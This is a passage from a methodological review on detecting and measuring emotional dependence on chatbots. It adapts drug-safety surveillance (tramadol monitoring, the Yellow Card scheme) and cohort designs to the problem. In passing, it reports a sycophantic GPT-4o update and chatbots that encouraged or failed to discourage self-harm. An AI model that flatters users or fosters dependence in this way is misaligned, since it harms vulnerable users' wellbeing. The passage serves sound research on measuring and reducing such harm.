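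*A postmarketing surveillance program to monitor Ultram (tramadol hydrochloride) abuse* describes a programme of active surveillance, in which investigators look for cases as well as waiting for reports. The programme's committee surveyed a network of drug abuse specialists, added the reports that had reached MedWatch, and estimated how many patients had received the drug so that it could calculate a rate. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the network had 255 specialists and the programme received 454 reports classified as abuse in its first three years. The estimated rate was one to three cases per 100,000 patients, which the magazine considered weak because the cases came from an unrepresentative sample.

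The committee also oversaw a study based on direct interviews with patients. Adams, Breiner and colleagues (2006), in *A Comparison of the Abuse Liability of Tramadol, NSAIDs, and Hydrocodone*, interviewed 11,352 people with chronic pain by telephone up to nine times over a year. They compared tramadol with anti-inflammatories (NSAIDs), which people hardly ever abuse, and hydrocodone, an opioid that people do abuse. Patients scored one point each for raising the dose without approval, taking the drug for other purposes, finding it hard to stop, and showing withdrawal. Withdrawal was scored only for patients who had stopped the drug. For them, three points out of four counted as possible abuse, and for the others, two out of three did.

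| Patients who met the definition | NSAIDs | Tramadol | Hydrocodone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in the year | 2.5% | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| More than once | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

Some 2.7% of people on tramadol met the definition, but so did 2.5% of people on anti-inflammatories, so most of the tramadol cases were probably false alarms. Without the comparison drugs, the tramadol figure could have looked alarming. If the score measures dependence and anti-inflammatories are the comparison, L in the formula for dependence liability is 0.002 for tramadol and 0.024 for hydrocodone.

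The interviewers also separated dependence from need. If a patient said that it would be hard to stop, they asked why, and did not count the answer as a sign of dependence if the patient meant that the pain would return. Interviewers could ask chatbot users the same question to distinguish practical reliance from emotional dependence.

The interviews flagged 2,700 tramadol patients per 100,000, while the surveillance programme estimated one to three per 100,000 a month, or at most 36 over twelve months. The gap shows how much an estimate can depend on whether investigators interview users or count reports. It does not measure under-reporting, because the definitions differed and most of the patients flagged were probably not dependent.

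The study had its own weaknesses. The manufacturer paid for it, and it excluded people whom doctors judged to have a current drug problem. Doctors could also change a patient's drug after the first prescription, and Adams and colleagues classified patients by the drug they were taking at each interview, which undid some of the benefit of randomisation.

Cicero, Inciardi and colleagues (2005), in *Rates of abuse of tramadol remain unchanged*, reported steady rates of abuse from 1994 to 2004. But MDedge, a medical news site, reports that emergency department visits mentioning tramadol rose by 165% between 1995 and 2002 and totalled more than 12,000. MedWatch received only 766 reports of abuse and 482 of withdrawal between 1995 and September 2004. Not every visit involved dependence, but the hospital data captured far more problems than the MedWatch reports did.

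The DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2013) reports that estimated emergency visits from non-medical use continued to rise, from 4,849 in 2004 to 16,251 in 2010. Visits can rise while the rate of abuse per patient stays steady if more people take the drug. The DEA therefore also looked at visits per 100,000 prescriptions and found a rate similar to that of propoxyphene, an opioid already in Schedule IV.

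Four petitions in late 2005 asked the DEA to control tramadol. The health department recommended Schedule IV in September 2010, and the DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2014) put the restriction into effect on 18 August 2014. That was more than 19 years after the drug went on sale and almost nine years after the petitions. Active surveillance had supplied a denominator, comparison drugs and cases that would otherwise have gone unreported, but it could not ensure that regulators acted quickly on what other data showed.

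### Who reports harm from chatbots

Reports about chatbots mostly go to volunteers, journalists and the companies themselves. Reiter points out in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that most people have never heard of the websites that collect these reports, so coverage is very uneven.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts submitted to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of the accounts, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Pairs of clinicians coded what each account described and found likely delusions in 55%, isolation in 57%, relationship breakdown in 33% and job loss in 17%. Four accounts described a suicide.

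The clinicians coded compulsive use when a person had impaired control and either put the chatbot ahead of other activities or kept using it despite recognised harm. This definition is close to emotional dependence, but it does not require that the person used the chatbot for company. The frequency of compulsive use depended on who wrote the account.

| Share of accounts that mention | Written by users | Written by others |
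|---|---|---|
| Compulsive use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Intensive use (most waking hours, or sessions of eight hours or overnight) | 14.7% | 31.1% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |

A reporting scheme that took accounts only from users, or only from families, would give a distorted picture of the harm. A wife can see that her husband has been talking to a chatbot all night, but she may not know that he has tried to stop, and he may not recognise that his beliefs have become delusional. The form may also have affected the answers, because it asked relatives outright whether the person had isolated themselves.

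Everyone who filled in the form already believed that a chatbot had caused harm, so the 13% of all accounts that mention compulsive use doesn't measure how common it is among users. Someone who was dependent but content would have had no reason to write. ChatGPT featured in 68% of the accounts, but this isn't evidence that it is more harmful than other chatbots, because it also received roughly 60% to 75% of web traffic to the main generative AI platforms in 2024 and 2025, according to figures in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

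In most of the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o and expanded ChatGPT's memory across conversations. These changes may have contributed to the harm, but the timing could also reflect growing chatbot use and the form's opening in August, when events from the spring and summer were fresh in people's minds.

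### What news coverage can and can't show

Selection is even stronger among cases found through news coverage. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) found 71 articles, published between September 2025 and January 2026, about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a clearly coded outcome, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a stay in a psychiatric hospital. These are counts of articles, so a death that ten newspapers covered could count ten times.

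Lawsuits drew much of the coverage, and 42 of the 45 articles with information on legal action mentioned one. Only four of the 71 articles acknowledged another possible explanation for what had happened, and only one of the 61 coded for evidence relied mainly on police or medical documents. Hudon searched for words such as "suicide", "psychosis" and "crisis", but not "dependence" or "addiction". Journalists were unlikely to write about someone who had quietly lost control of their chatbot use, and the search would probably have missed such a story anyway.

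Public databases of AI incidents draw on the same news coverage. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor of AI incidents for US cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Matches rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After removing duplicates and general stories about chatbot risks, they were left with one case in 2024 and three in 2025. The increase in matches therefore mostly reflects how much journalists wrote, and it does not measure dependence.

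To find out whether chatbots had become more dangerous, Mengesha and colleagues also estimated how often they may have responded badly to Americans seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, the number of conversations that went badly rose by two-thirds, while their share fell from 60% to a third.

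The method is more useful than the totals, because the estimates apply OpenAI's scores on deliberately difficult test conversations to ordinary ones and assume that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% probability to their conclusion that exposure was rising while harm per conversation fell. They add that some harms are too diffuse or private to appear in incident reports, so researchers need surveys and company data to measure them.

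Researchers can find cases of harm in medical records without relying on anyone to seek out a reporting website. Reiter describes a study of psychiatric notes in Denmark that found 38 cases of harm from chatbot use between September 2022 and June 2025, affecting fewer than 0.1% of patients. The study can give a rate because the total number of patients is known, but it can detect harm only in psychiatric patients whose clinicians knew about their chatbot use and wrote it down.

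### Adapting the Yellow Card scheme

In the United Kingdom, patients and professionals report suspected side effects through the Yellow Card scheme, run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting the scheme to collect reports of mental health harm from AI. Clinicians would identify cases, the scheme would compile them, developers would use them to fix their models, and regulators would check the result.

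Britain already has part of a system for collecting such reports. According to the RCGP's *Yellow Card Scheme*, a page from Britain's professional body for family doctors, anyone can report a problem with a medical device, including software, apps and AI. The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies* (2025) lists AI therapy chatbots enabling suicidal thoughts or delusions as an example of what manufacturers should report.

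A general-purpose chatbot is not usually a medical device. Even some mental health apps count as wellbeing or lifestyle products, as Digital Health's *MHRA issues guidance for people using mental health apps* notes. *AI and mental healthcare*, a British review of ethics and regulation, found that every case of severe harm it identified came from companion chatbots that people were using for a purpose their makers had not intended. A scheme that accepted reports only about medical devices would exclude the products involved in all of those cases.

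Widening the scheme has clear advantages because the MHRA is independent of chatbot companies, has experience of assessing reports, and accepts them from families as well as patients. It could also extend the Black Triangle, a symbol that marks medicines under additional monitoring, to new chatbots. The GMC's *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices*, which sets professional standards for British doctors, tells them to report any suspected reaction to medicines with this symbol but only serious ones to other medicines. A similar rule for new chatbots could bring in reports of lost sleep or failed attempts to stop using them before anyone reached a crisis.

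But a wider scheme would still depend on someone recognising the harm and choosing to report it, and its coders would need suitable terms. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes a classification that includes emotional dependence and social withdrawal, and sorts events by severity, presumed mechanism, user vulnerability and system features. It does not assume that the chatbot caused the event. That is the right starting point for a reporting scheme, although the MHRA would have to test whether different coders classified the same report consistently. In the analysis by Morrin and colleagues, agreement between the two raters on addiction was only 0.52 (kappa), even though both had clinical experience.

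### Sharing company data

Reiter notes that user feedback and usage data go to chatbot companies, which treat them as commercially sensitive. Without these data, a regulator can count reports but can't calculate a rate. Companies could publish monthly totals of active users and hours of use for each model version, grouped by age and country, without releasing anyone's conversations.

Suppose a regulator receives 30 reports of dependence during 50 million user-months with an old model, and 90 during 60 million user-months with its replacement. The reporting rate has risen from 0.6 to 1.5 per million user-months, a factor of 2.5. To check whether publicity explains the increase, the regulator could look at complaints that the new model should not affect, such as those about billing errors. If the rate of those complaints had also risen by a factor of 2.5, people might have become more willing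 to complain. If it had stayed level, the increase in dependence reports would be worth investigating, though a news story about dependence alone could still have caused it.

Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that secure conversation logs could help investigators review serious incidents, much as flight recorders do in aviation, but they recognise the risk to privacy. Asking for consent case by case would limit that risk. A person who files a report could authorise the company to send the regulator the model version, dates and hours of use, and decide separately whether to share any conversations. An independent committee should classify the cases, as one did for tramadol, because a company has a financial interest in finding few of them.

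### What a chatbot report should contain

The Human Line Project's form for relatives had questions about which platform the person used, whether the person had become isolated by choice and what type of harm had occurred, but none about the model version, memory settings, length of use or the effect of stopping. Morrin and colleagues could establish how long someone had used the chatbot in only 64 of the 185 accounts. A form to assess dependence would need to collect more detail.

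| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Product | App, model version, and dates of any change | Behaviour can change while the product's name stays the same |
| Memory | Whether it was on, and since when | Stored details may help the chatbot to hold someone's attention |
| Persona | Role, voice, custom instructions and notifications | Two people may use the same model as a tutor and as a partner |
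| Duration of use | Date of first use, hours a day then and now, and use at night | Shows whether the harm followed a rise in use |
| Control | Attempts to cut down, and how many failed | Separates dependence from heavy use |
| Prior condition | Mental illness, loneliness, poor sleep, medication and recent losses before first use | Helps to identify other causes |
| Effect of stopping | Why the person stopped, what improved, what got worse, and what happened if they restarted | Helps to tell withdrawal from other harm |
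| Reporter | User, relative or clinician, and how they know | Each notices different things |

Every field on a report form should have separate answers for "no" and "not known". Morrin and colleagues found a previous psychiatric diagnosis in 55% of users' own accounts and in 9% of those written by other people, but the form for relatives had no question about previous diagnoses. An analyst who treated the blanks as "no" would wrongly conclude that most of the people in relatives' accounts had previously been well.

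The question about stopping needs two parts, one for what improved and one for what got worse, because they point to different harms. Suppose Adeel deletes a companion app after a year. Within three days he is sleeping seven hours a night instead of four, but he is restless and thinks about the app all day. The better sleep suggests that late-night use had been keeping him awake, while the restlessness suggests dependence, especially if it stops within minutes of his reinstalling the app. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a user who reported physical stress and chest pain when not chatting with AI. An assessor would want to know how soon after a chat the pain began, how long it lasted, and whether a doctor had looked for another cause.

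The reason someone stopped using a chatbot also matters. At least 39 people in the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed had spent time in hospital. If someone loses access to a chatbot on the day they enter hospital and then improves, the improvement could be due to medication, sleep or care from the staff, so it would be weak evidence that the chatbot had caused the illness.

Few people could fill in the whole form from memory. The app could supply the version, settings and hours of use at the user's request, and a separate website could take reports from relatives without access to the account. Only the four basic items should be compulsory, because requiring every detail would discourage people from reporting.

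### Why dependence goes unreported

Dependence can be harder to report than a crisis, which has a date and often involves an ambulance, a hospital record or a lawyer. Dependence may develop gradually from ten extra minutes of use a night, with no clear start. The user may blame the lost sleep on a bad month at work. Admitting to a loss of control can also be embarrassing, particularly if the conversations were romantic.

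For a case to reach a regulator, someone has to notice the harm, link it to the chatbot, know where to report it and take the trouble to do so. The chance of a report is roughly the chances of each step multiplied together.

| | Crisis | Gradual dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 90% | 30% |
| They link it to the chatbot | 50% | 40% |
| They know where to report it | 20% | 20% |
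| They send a report | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of a report | 4.5% | 0.24% |

If 1,000 people had a crisis and 10,000 became dependent, the regulator would receive about 45 reports of crises but only about 24 of dependence. A publicity campaign that only told people where to report would help with just one of the four steps.

A better approach could follow the network of specialists that monitored tramadol abuse. Every three months, a regulator could ask the same few hundred therapists, family doctors, school counsellors and addiction clinics how many new patients had tried and failed to cut down their chatbot use. They would reply even if there were none, and would state how many patients they had asked. Dependent users would not have to recognise the problem and file a report themselves. The survey would still miss people who never see a professional, including some of the loneliest users.

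## Studying dependence in usage records and cohorts

Chatbot companies hold records of everyone who uses their products, including people who never see a clinician or report a problem. Researchers can use these records to count the people who show signs of dependence. To find out whether the chatbot caused the dependence, they need cohorts, which are groups of people they follow over time.

### Counting attached users

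In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.03% of messages show potentially heightened emotional attachment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people a week.

The two estimates suggest that attached users mostly write about other things. If they send as many messages as the average user, about a fifth of their messages show attachment (0.03 / 0.15). If they send five times the average, only 4% do. A reviewer who read one random message from an attached user would usually see no sign of attachment.

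OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as it refines its definitions, and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. If the share rose to 0.20% after a new model came out, the cause could be the model or a new way of counting. OpenAI could tell which by applying the old and new methods to the same conversations.

In a larger study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked at how emotional conversations are distributed among users. They ran 25 classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. (The abstract on the MIT Media Lab's website gives more than 4 million.) Each classifier is a language model instructed to look for one sign, such as loneliness or a pet name, and no person read the conversations.

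The study compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Among about 6,000 power users who wrote mainly in English, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a few people in the top tenth triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations. In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend, though power users were slightly more likely to. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the answers may not represent voice users well.

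Estimates also depend on whether researchers count people, conversations or messages. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. Privacy rules limited them to single transcripts, so they could not count users. If vulnerable people had ten times as many conversations as other users, and showed signs of vulnerability in all of them, they would make up only about one user in 3,000.

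The same difference helps explain why surveys find so much more emotional use than message counts do. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey found such use among 27% of American adult internet users. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Both figures can be true if many people write a few personal messages among hundreds about work.

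### When most flags are wrong

As with questionnaires, false alarms can outnumber real cases when a condition is rare, even if the classifier is accurate. Suppose that 0.15% of a million weekly users are attached, and that a classifier flags 90% of attached users (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of other users unflagged (its specificity). It would flag 1,350 attached users and 9,985 users who are not attached.

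| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not attached | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users, or 12%, are attached. A company that treated every flagged user as attached would report a prevalence of 1.13%, more than seven times the true figure.

If the company knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct the estimate:

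prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this gives a prevalence of 0.15%, but the result depends heavily on the specificity. The same flagged share would imply a prevalence of 0.04% if the true specificity were 98.9%, and 0.26% if it were 99.1%. To know the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, clinicians would have to review about 38,000 users who are not attached. OpenAI published its estimate without the classifier's sensitivity or specificity.

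A validation sample is a more efficient way to correct the count. Clinicians review random samples of flagged and unflagged users, and the company scales up the results. Suppose they confirm attachment in 119 of 1,000 flagged users and 1 of 5,000 unflagged users. The company would then estimate that about 1,349 of all flagged users and 198 of all unflagged users are attached, for a prevalence of 0.15%.

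The unflagged sample is the weaker part of this estimate. Finding one case among 5,000 users is compatible with anywhere from almost no missed users to about 1,100. Clinicians could narrow that range by reviewing more of the users who scored just below the flagging threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

Error rates may also differ between light and heavy users. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 500, and a single flagged message flags the whole conversation. If the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 2% of 10-message conversations but 33% of 200-message ones. Heavy users would then look more attached simply because they write more. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias in classifiers that judge single messages. For their platform study, they had each classifier judge a conversation as a whole, which should reduce the problem.

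The question given to the classifier can also create false cases. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model required to name a problem in every conversation will find one even in ordinary conversations, and recommends giving the model an explicit option such as "nothing notable".

Researchers would also have to interview some flagged users to estimate how many are dependent, because the flags would not show this even if they perfectly matched clinicians' reading of transcripts.

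### From a weekly share to everyone affected

A weekly share does not show how many people are ever affected, because that depends on how long attachment lasts. Suppose the weekly share, P, stays constant, everyone uses the chatbot every week, and each affected person has one episode lasting D weeks. The share affected at some point in a year is then

P × (1 + 51 / D)

| Length of an episode | Affected in any week | Affected during the year |
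|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.15% | 7.8% |
| 10 weeks | 0.15% | 0.9% |
| 26 weeks | 0.15% | 0.4% |
| 52 weeks | 0.15% | 0.3% |

The same weekly figure could therefore come from many people who each have one intense week or from a few who have a lasting problem. Only the lasting problem resembles dependence, and the two cases would call for different responses.

Many people don't use a chatbot every week. Someone who opens it once a month appears in only about a quarter of the weekly counts, so weekly figures over-represent frequent users. A company could instead follow everyone who first used its chatbot in January for a year. But it shouldn't count everyone flagged as dependent at least once, because false alarms accumulate. With 99% specificity and independent errors, 41% of unaffected users would be flagged at least once in 52 weekly checks. Requiring flags in several consecutive weeks would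 exclude most of these false positives.

### Why heavy users may be lonelier

The Gallup survey could not show why young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. Using the chatbot may have made them lonelier, but loneliness may also have led them to use chatbots more (reverse causation), or something else, such as a divorce, may have increased both (confounding).

Other one-time surveys have the same limit, and their results differ. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism, social network size and problematic use were related to it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely, but among these users, those who were more emotionally dependent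 were lonelier.

Forum membership gives some idea of who chooses companion apps. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) compared Reddit forums about AI companions with forums about human relationships. Members of the companion forums appeared to be younger, more often male and more prone to unhealthy coping, such as withdrawing from others. The researchers inferred these traits from the other forums members used, so the results describe communities better than individuals.

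The study by Phang and colleagues shows how such choices can mislead researchers. On ChatGPT, voice conversations triggered most of their emotional classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations did. In the accompanying trial, which assigned access to voice at random, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice made emotional conversations more common. They concluded that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. With usage records alone, OpenAI might have blamed voice mode for the difference.

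Samples of current users also leave out people who have quit. Suppose 1,000 people start using an app. It disrupts the sleep of 100 of them, and 80 of those quit, while 300 of the other 900 also quit. A survey of current users would find the sleep problem in 20 of 620, or about 3%, even though the app disrupted the sleep of 10% of those who started.

A survey of current users is more likely to overestimate dependence than to underestimate it, because dependent people find it hard to leave. If 1,000 people start using a system, 20 become dependent and stay, and 600 of the others leave, a survey of the remaining 400 would find that 5% are dependent, although only 2% of those who started became dependent.

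### Comparing new users

Drug researchers often begin follow-up with a person's first prescription, so that the study includes people who soon stop taking the drug. They compare new users of one drug with new users of another for the same condition, because people who take neither may be healthier. A chatbot study could compare people who start using a companion app for comfort with people who start using a general-purpose chatbot for the same reason.

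The key assumption is that, among people with the same measured characteristics, the choice of product is unrelated to the risk of dependence. This would fail if the loneliest people chose the companion app because it was advertised as a partner, and the researchers' questionnaire did not measure how lonely they were. New users are also becoming hard to find, because someone who installs Replika today may already have spent a year confiding in ChatGPT.

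*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched companion chatbot users with non-users who had similar propensity scores, which estimate how likely a person is to use such a chatbot given their measured characteristics. It then compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if users' loneliness scores rise from 50 to 58 while matched non-users' scores rise from 50 to 52, the estimated effect is 8 − 2 = 6 points.

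Companion users' language showed more interest in other people, but also more grief, loneliness and suicidal thinking. Difference-in-differences assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot. That could easily be false for companion apps, because people may install one just after a breakup, when their loneliness would have risen anyway.

### Emulating a trial

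In another approach, researchers describe the randomised trial they would ideally run, then copy each part as closely as they can with existing records. Epidemiologists call this emulating a target trial. Researchers have to decide who is eligible, when follow-up starts and which patterns of use they are comparing.

Emulating a trial prevents some errors of timing. Suppose researchers define heavy users as people who opened an app every day for six months, then count long hospital stays from the first day of that period. Someone who spent a month in hospital without a phone could not have qualified as a heavy user, so heavy use would appear to protect against long hospital stays. In a trial, researchers assign people to groups before they know what will happen to them, and an emulation has to classify people using only what was known at that point.

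The method assumes that the records include every important factor that affects both use and harm. ChatGPT's records fall well short. Phang and colleagues note that the platform does not collect basic information such as gender or earlier experience with AI, and a company would need a questionnaire to measure loneliness reliably.

Continuing use creates another difficulty, because loneliness can be both a result of last month's use and a cause of next month's. If researchers adjust for it in an ordinary regression, they may remove part of the chatbot's effect. If they ignore it, confounding remains. They can deal with this by weighting each person by

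1 / (probability of the use they chose, given their history)

If 80% of very lonely users continue heavy use and 20% cut down, each user who continues counts as 1.25 people and each who cuts down counts as five. This balances loneliness between the two groups while preserving the effect of earlier use on loneliness.

Weighting works only if people with every kind of history sometimes cut down and sometimes continue. Dependence makes this less likely because people who have lost control seldom manage to cut down. If one in 50 does, that person counts as 50 people, and a single unusual case could determine the result. If none do, the records contain no comparison for them.

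### Using each person as their own control

Researchers can also compare a person's weeks of heavy use with their weeks of light use. Suppose Marta misses six days of work in 12 heavy weeks and five in 40 light ones. She misses 0.5 days per heavy week and 0.125 per light week, a ratio of four. Her personality and childhood can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both sets of weeks.

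The comparison assumes that nothing else affecting the outcome changes along with use, and that the effects of heavy use end when it does. If Marta had flu, she might miss work and chat more because she was stuck at home. The method is better suited to immediate effects, such as lost sleep after a late-night conversation, than to dependence, which builds up over weeks and may persist in the weeks that researchers treat as unexposed. Outages avoid the first problem because users don't choose when they happen.

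### Separating changes within a person from differences between people

With at least three surveys of the same people, researchers can separate each person's usual level of use and loneliness from temporary changes. They estimate how far each person is above or below their own usual level at each survey, then fit an equation such as

next loneliness deviation = a × present loneliness deviation + b × present use deviation + error

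The coefficient b shows whether people who use a chatbot more than they usually do are later lonelier than they usually are. A second equation, with use as the outcome, tests the opposite direction. Having people in the sample who are always lonely and always heavy users does not by itself make b positive.

This design assumes that no temporary event affects both use and loneliness, and that the surveys are the right distance apart. Someone who was laid off could start using a chatbot more at once and become lonelier some months later, as they lost touch with colleagues. If a chatbot affected loneliness for only two weeks, surveys four months apart would probably miss the effect.

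### What the year-long cohorts found

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a lack of long-term studies among the weaknesses of research on AI and mental health. Two cohort studies published in 2026, each a year long, have begun to fill this gap.

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that at each survey, 26% to 30% had used chatbots socially in the previous four months.

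People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose social use increased also tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. The researchers accounted for major events such as a breakup, a move or the birth of a child, so such events are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict less connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so chatbots may affect passing feelings of isolation first. That is plausible, but the study measured isolation with a single question, only 979 people completed all four surveys, and Folk and Dunn call their analysis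 exploratory. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness, although the latter has some support from the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which two weeks without AI reduced loneliness.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. The table gives standardised coefficients, so a value of 0.43 means that people one standard deviation higher on the first measure were, on average, 0.43 standard deviations higher on the second, after adjustment for other factors.

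| First measure | Second measure | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use at the start | Intensity a year later | 0.43 |
| Intensity of use at the start | Use for companionship a year later | 0.32 |
| Intensity of use at the start | Well-being a year later, direct link | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Intensity of use at follow-up | Time with people in person at follow-up | −0.17 |
| Time with people in person at follow-up | Well-being at follow-up | 0.14 to 0.15 |

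Zhang and colleagues multiplied the last two coefficients to estimate how far heavier use might lower well-being by reducing time with other people. The result was very small, about −0.02 standard deviations. They interpret it as consistent with chatbots displacing human company.

But they measured time with other people only at follow-up, so they can't show that it fell. Someone who became depressed during the year might have gone out less, used the chatbot more and felt worse, even if the chatbot did no harm. With only two surveys, they also couldn't track how each person varied around their own usual levels.

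The study handled quitters better than many other studies do. Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped, and Zhang and colleagues counted their use as zero instead of excluding them. Excluding them gave similar results. But they describe these people both as having left Character.AI and as no longer using chatbots. If some had moved to ChatGPT, zero would understate their chatbot use. The sample also left out people who had quit in their first month, because participants had to have used the app for longer than that to join.

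The loss of 63% of participants is a greater concern. Many had left the recruitment website, but the odds of returning were also about 37% lower for each standard deviation increase in use at the start (e^−0.46 = 0.63). The people most likely to be dependent were therefore harder to follow. Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which models who returns and adjusts the results. It works best with a factor that affects whether people return but not their well-being. The model included how many tasks each participant had completed on the recruitment website, which strongly predicted who returned. But people with time for many online tasks may also see less of their friends, which would weaken the correction.

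Phang and colleagues followed their power users for up to three months. Among those with at least 14 days of use, emotional signs mostly stayed level or became less common, but they increased in a small group. Some of the decline may be regression to the mean, because people were counted as power users after an unusually heavy day and were likely to return towards their normal behaviour. The researchers lacked information about users' lives, so they could not tell whether the model or an outside event caused the increases.

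The two year-long cohorts provide evidence about loneliness, well-being and continued use. Neither measured dependence as impaired control with resulting harm, so they can't supply a value for L in the formula for dependence liability.

### A cohort study that could estimate dependence liability

Researchers could estimate L by studying new users if two companies cooperated. They would test whether, among adults looking for someone to talk to, a companion app makes more people dependent than a general-purpose chatbot does.

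| Part of the study | Specification |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults who open an account with either product, say they want comfort or company, and have not used any chatbot for that purpose in the past six months |
| Start of follow-up | The first conversation, immediately after a baseline questionnaire |
| Comparison | New users of the companion app against new users of the general-purpose chatbot |
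| Main endpoint | Impaired control and resulting harm at two monthly checks in a row |
| Follow-up | 12 months for everyone, including people who quit or change products |
| Main result | The difference between the groups in the share who reach the endpoint |

The baseline questionnaire would cover loneliness, mental health, sleep, recent losses, contact with friends and past difficulty controlling habits. Researchers would use the answers to make the groups comparable. As in a trial, clinicians would confirm who had reached the endpoint.

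If 2% of companion users and 1% of the others became dependent, about 2,300 people per group would have to complete the study for it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it lost the same share of participants as the Character.AI cohort, it would have to recruit about 6,200 per group. Adjusting for differences between the groups could raise that number.

The researchers could check for remaining confounding by asking about missed work in the six months before first use. If the companion group was already missing more work than the other group, a similar gap afterwards would be weak evidence that the app caused it.

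They could also calculate how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain the result. For a risk ratio R above 1, the figure, called the E-value, is

R + √(R × (R − 1))

If dependence were twice as common in the companion group, the E-value would be 2 + √2, or about 3.4. To account for the whole difference, a hidden factor would have to be linked to both the choice of app and dependence by risk ratios of about 3.4 each, or more weakly to one and more strongly to the other. Severe loneliness might be linked that strongly to both, so the baseline questionnaire must measure it well.

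For each consenting participant, the companies would need to share, under a code instead of a name:

- the dates of first and last use, and daily minutes with times of day
- the model version, memory and voice settings, and any persona on each date
- notifications the app sent, and whether the person opened them
- account deletions, reinstallations and any time limits the person set or overrode
- weekly classifier flags, with the classifier's measured error rates

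Researchers would not need the conversations themselves. Phang and colleagues showed that usage records can be linked to surveys when they connected survey answers to internal user identifiers at OpenAI. But outsiders seldom have such access. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is studying court documents partly because chatbot conversations are usually private.

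Anthropic's 2026 pilot gave three outside groups more access than usual. They chose their own questions and could publish findings that Anthropic disliked, but they received only aggregate results. Each study drew a new random sample of about 250,000 conversations, so nobody could follow the same users over time. A cohort study would need individual consent and records that stay linked for a year.

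The companies should also publish grouped figures for people who decline to take part, including their hours of use, night-time use and how long they keep their accounts. If these people used the companion app at night twice as often as participants, the study would probably underestimate the app's harm.

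## What happens to users when a chatbot is changed or withdrawn

In cohort studies, people decide how much to use a chatbot, so loneliness can be a cause of their use as well as a result. When a company changes or withdraws a chatbot, its users do not choose the date, and researchers can compare their distress before and after it. How long the distress lasts and what relieves it can also help show whether those users were dependent.

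### Why stopping is informative

As in drug trials, the course of symptoms after someone stops using a chatbot can help distinguish withdrawal from a return of the original problem. Withdrawal can bring new symptoms and often fades within weeks, whereas an old problem such as insomnia gradually returns to its earlier level and stays there. A former user of sleeping pills who misses them but sleeps well is disappointed, which is different from both withdrawal and relapse.

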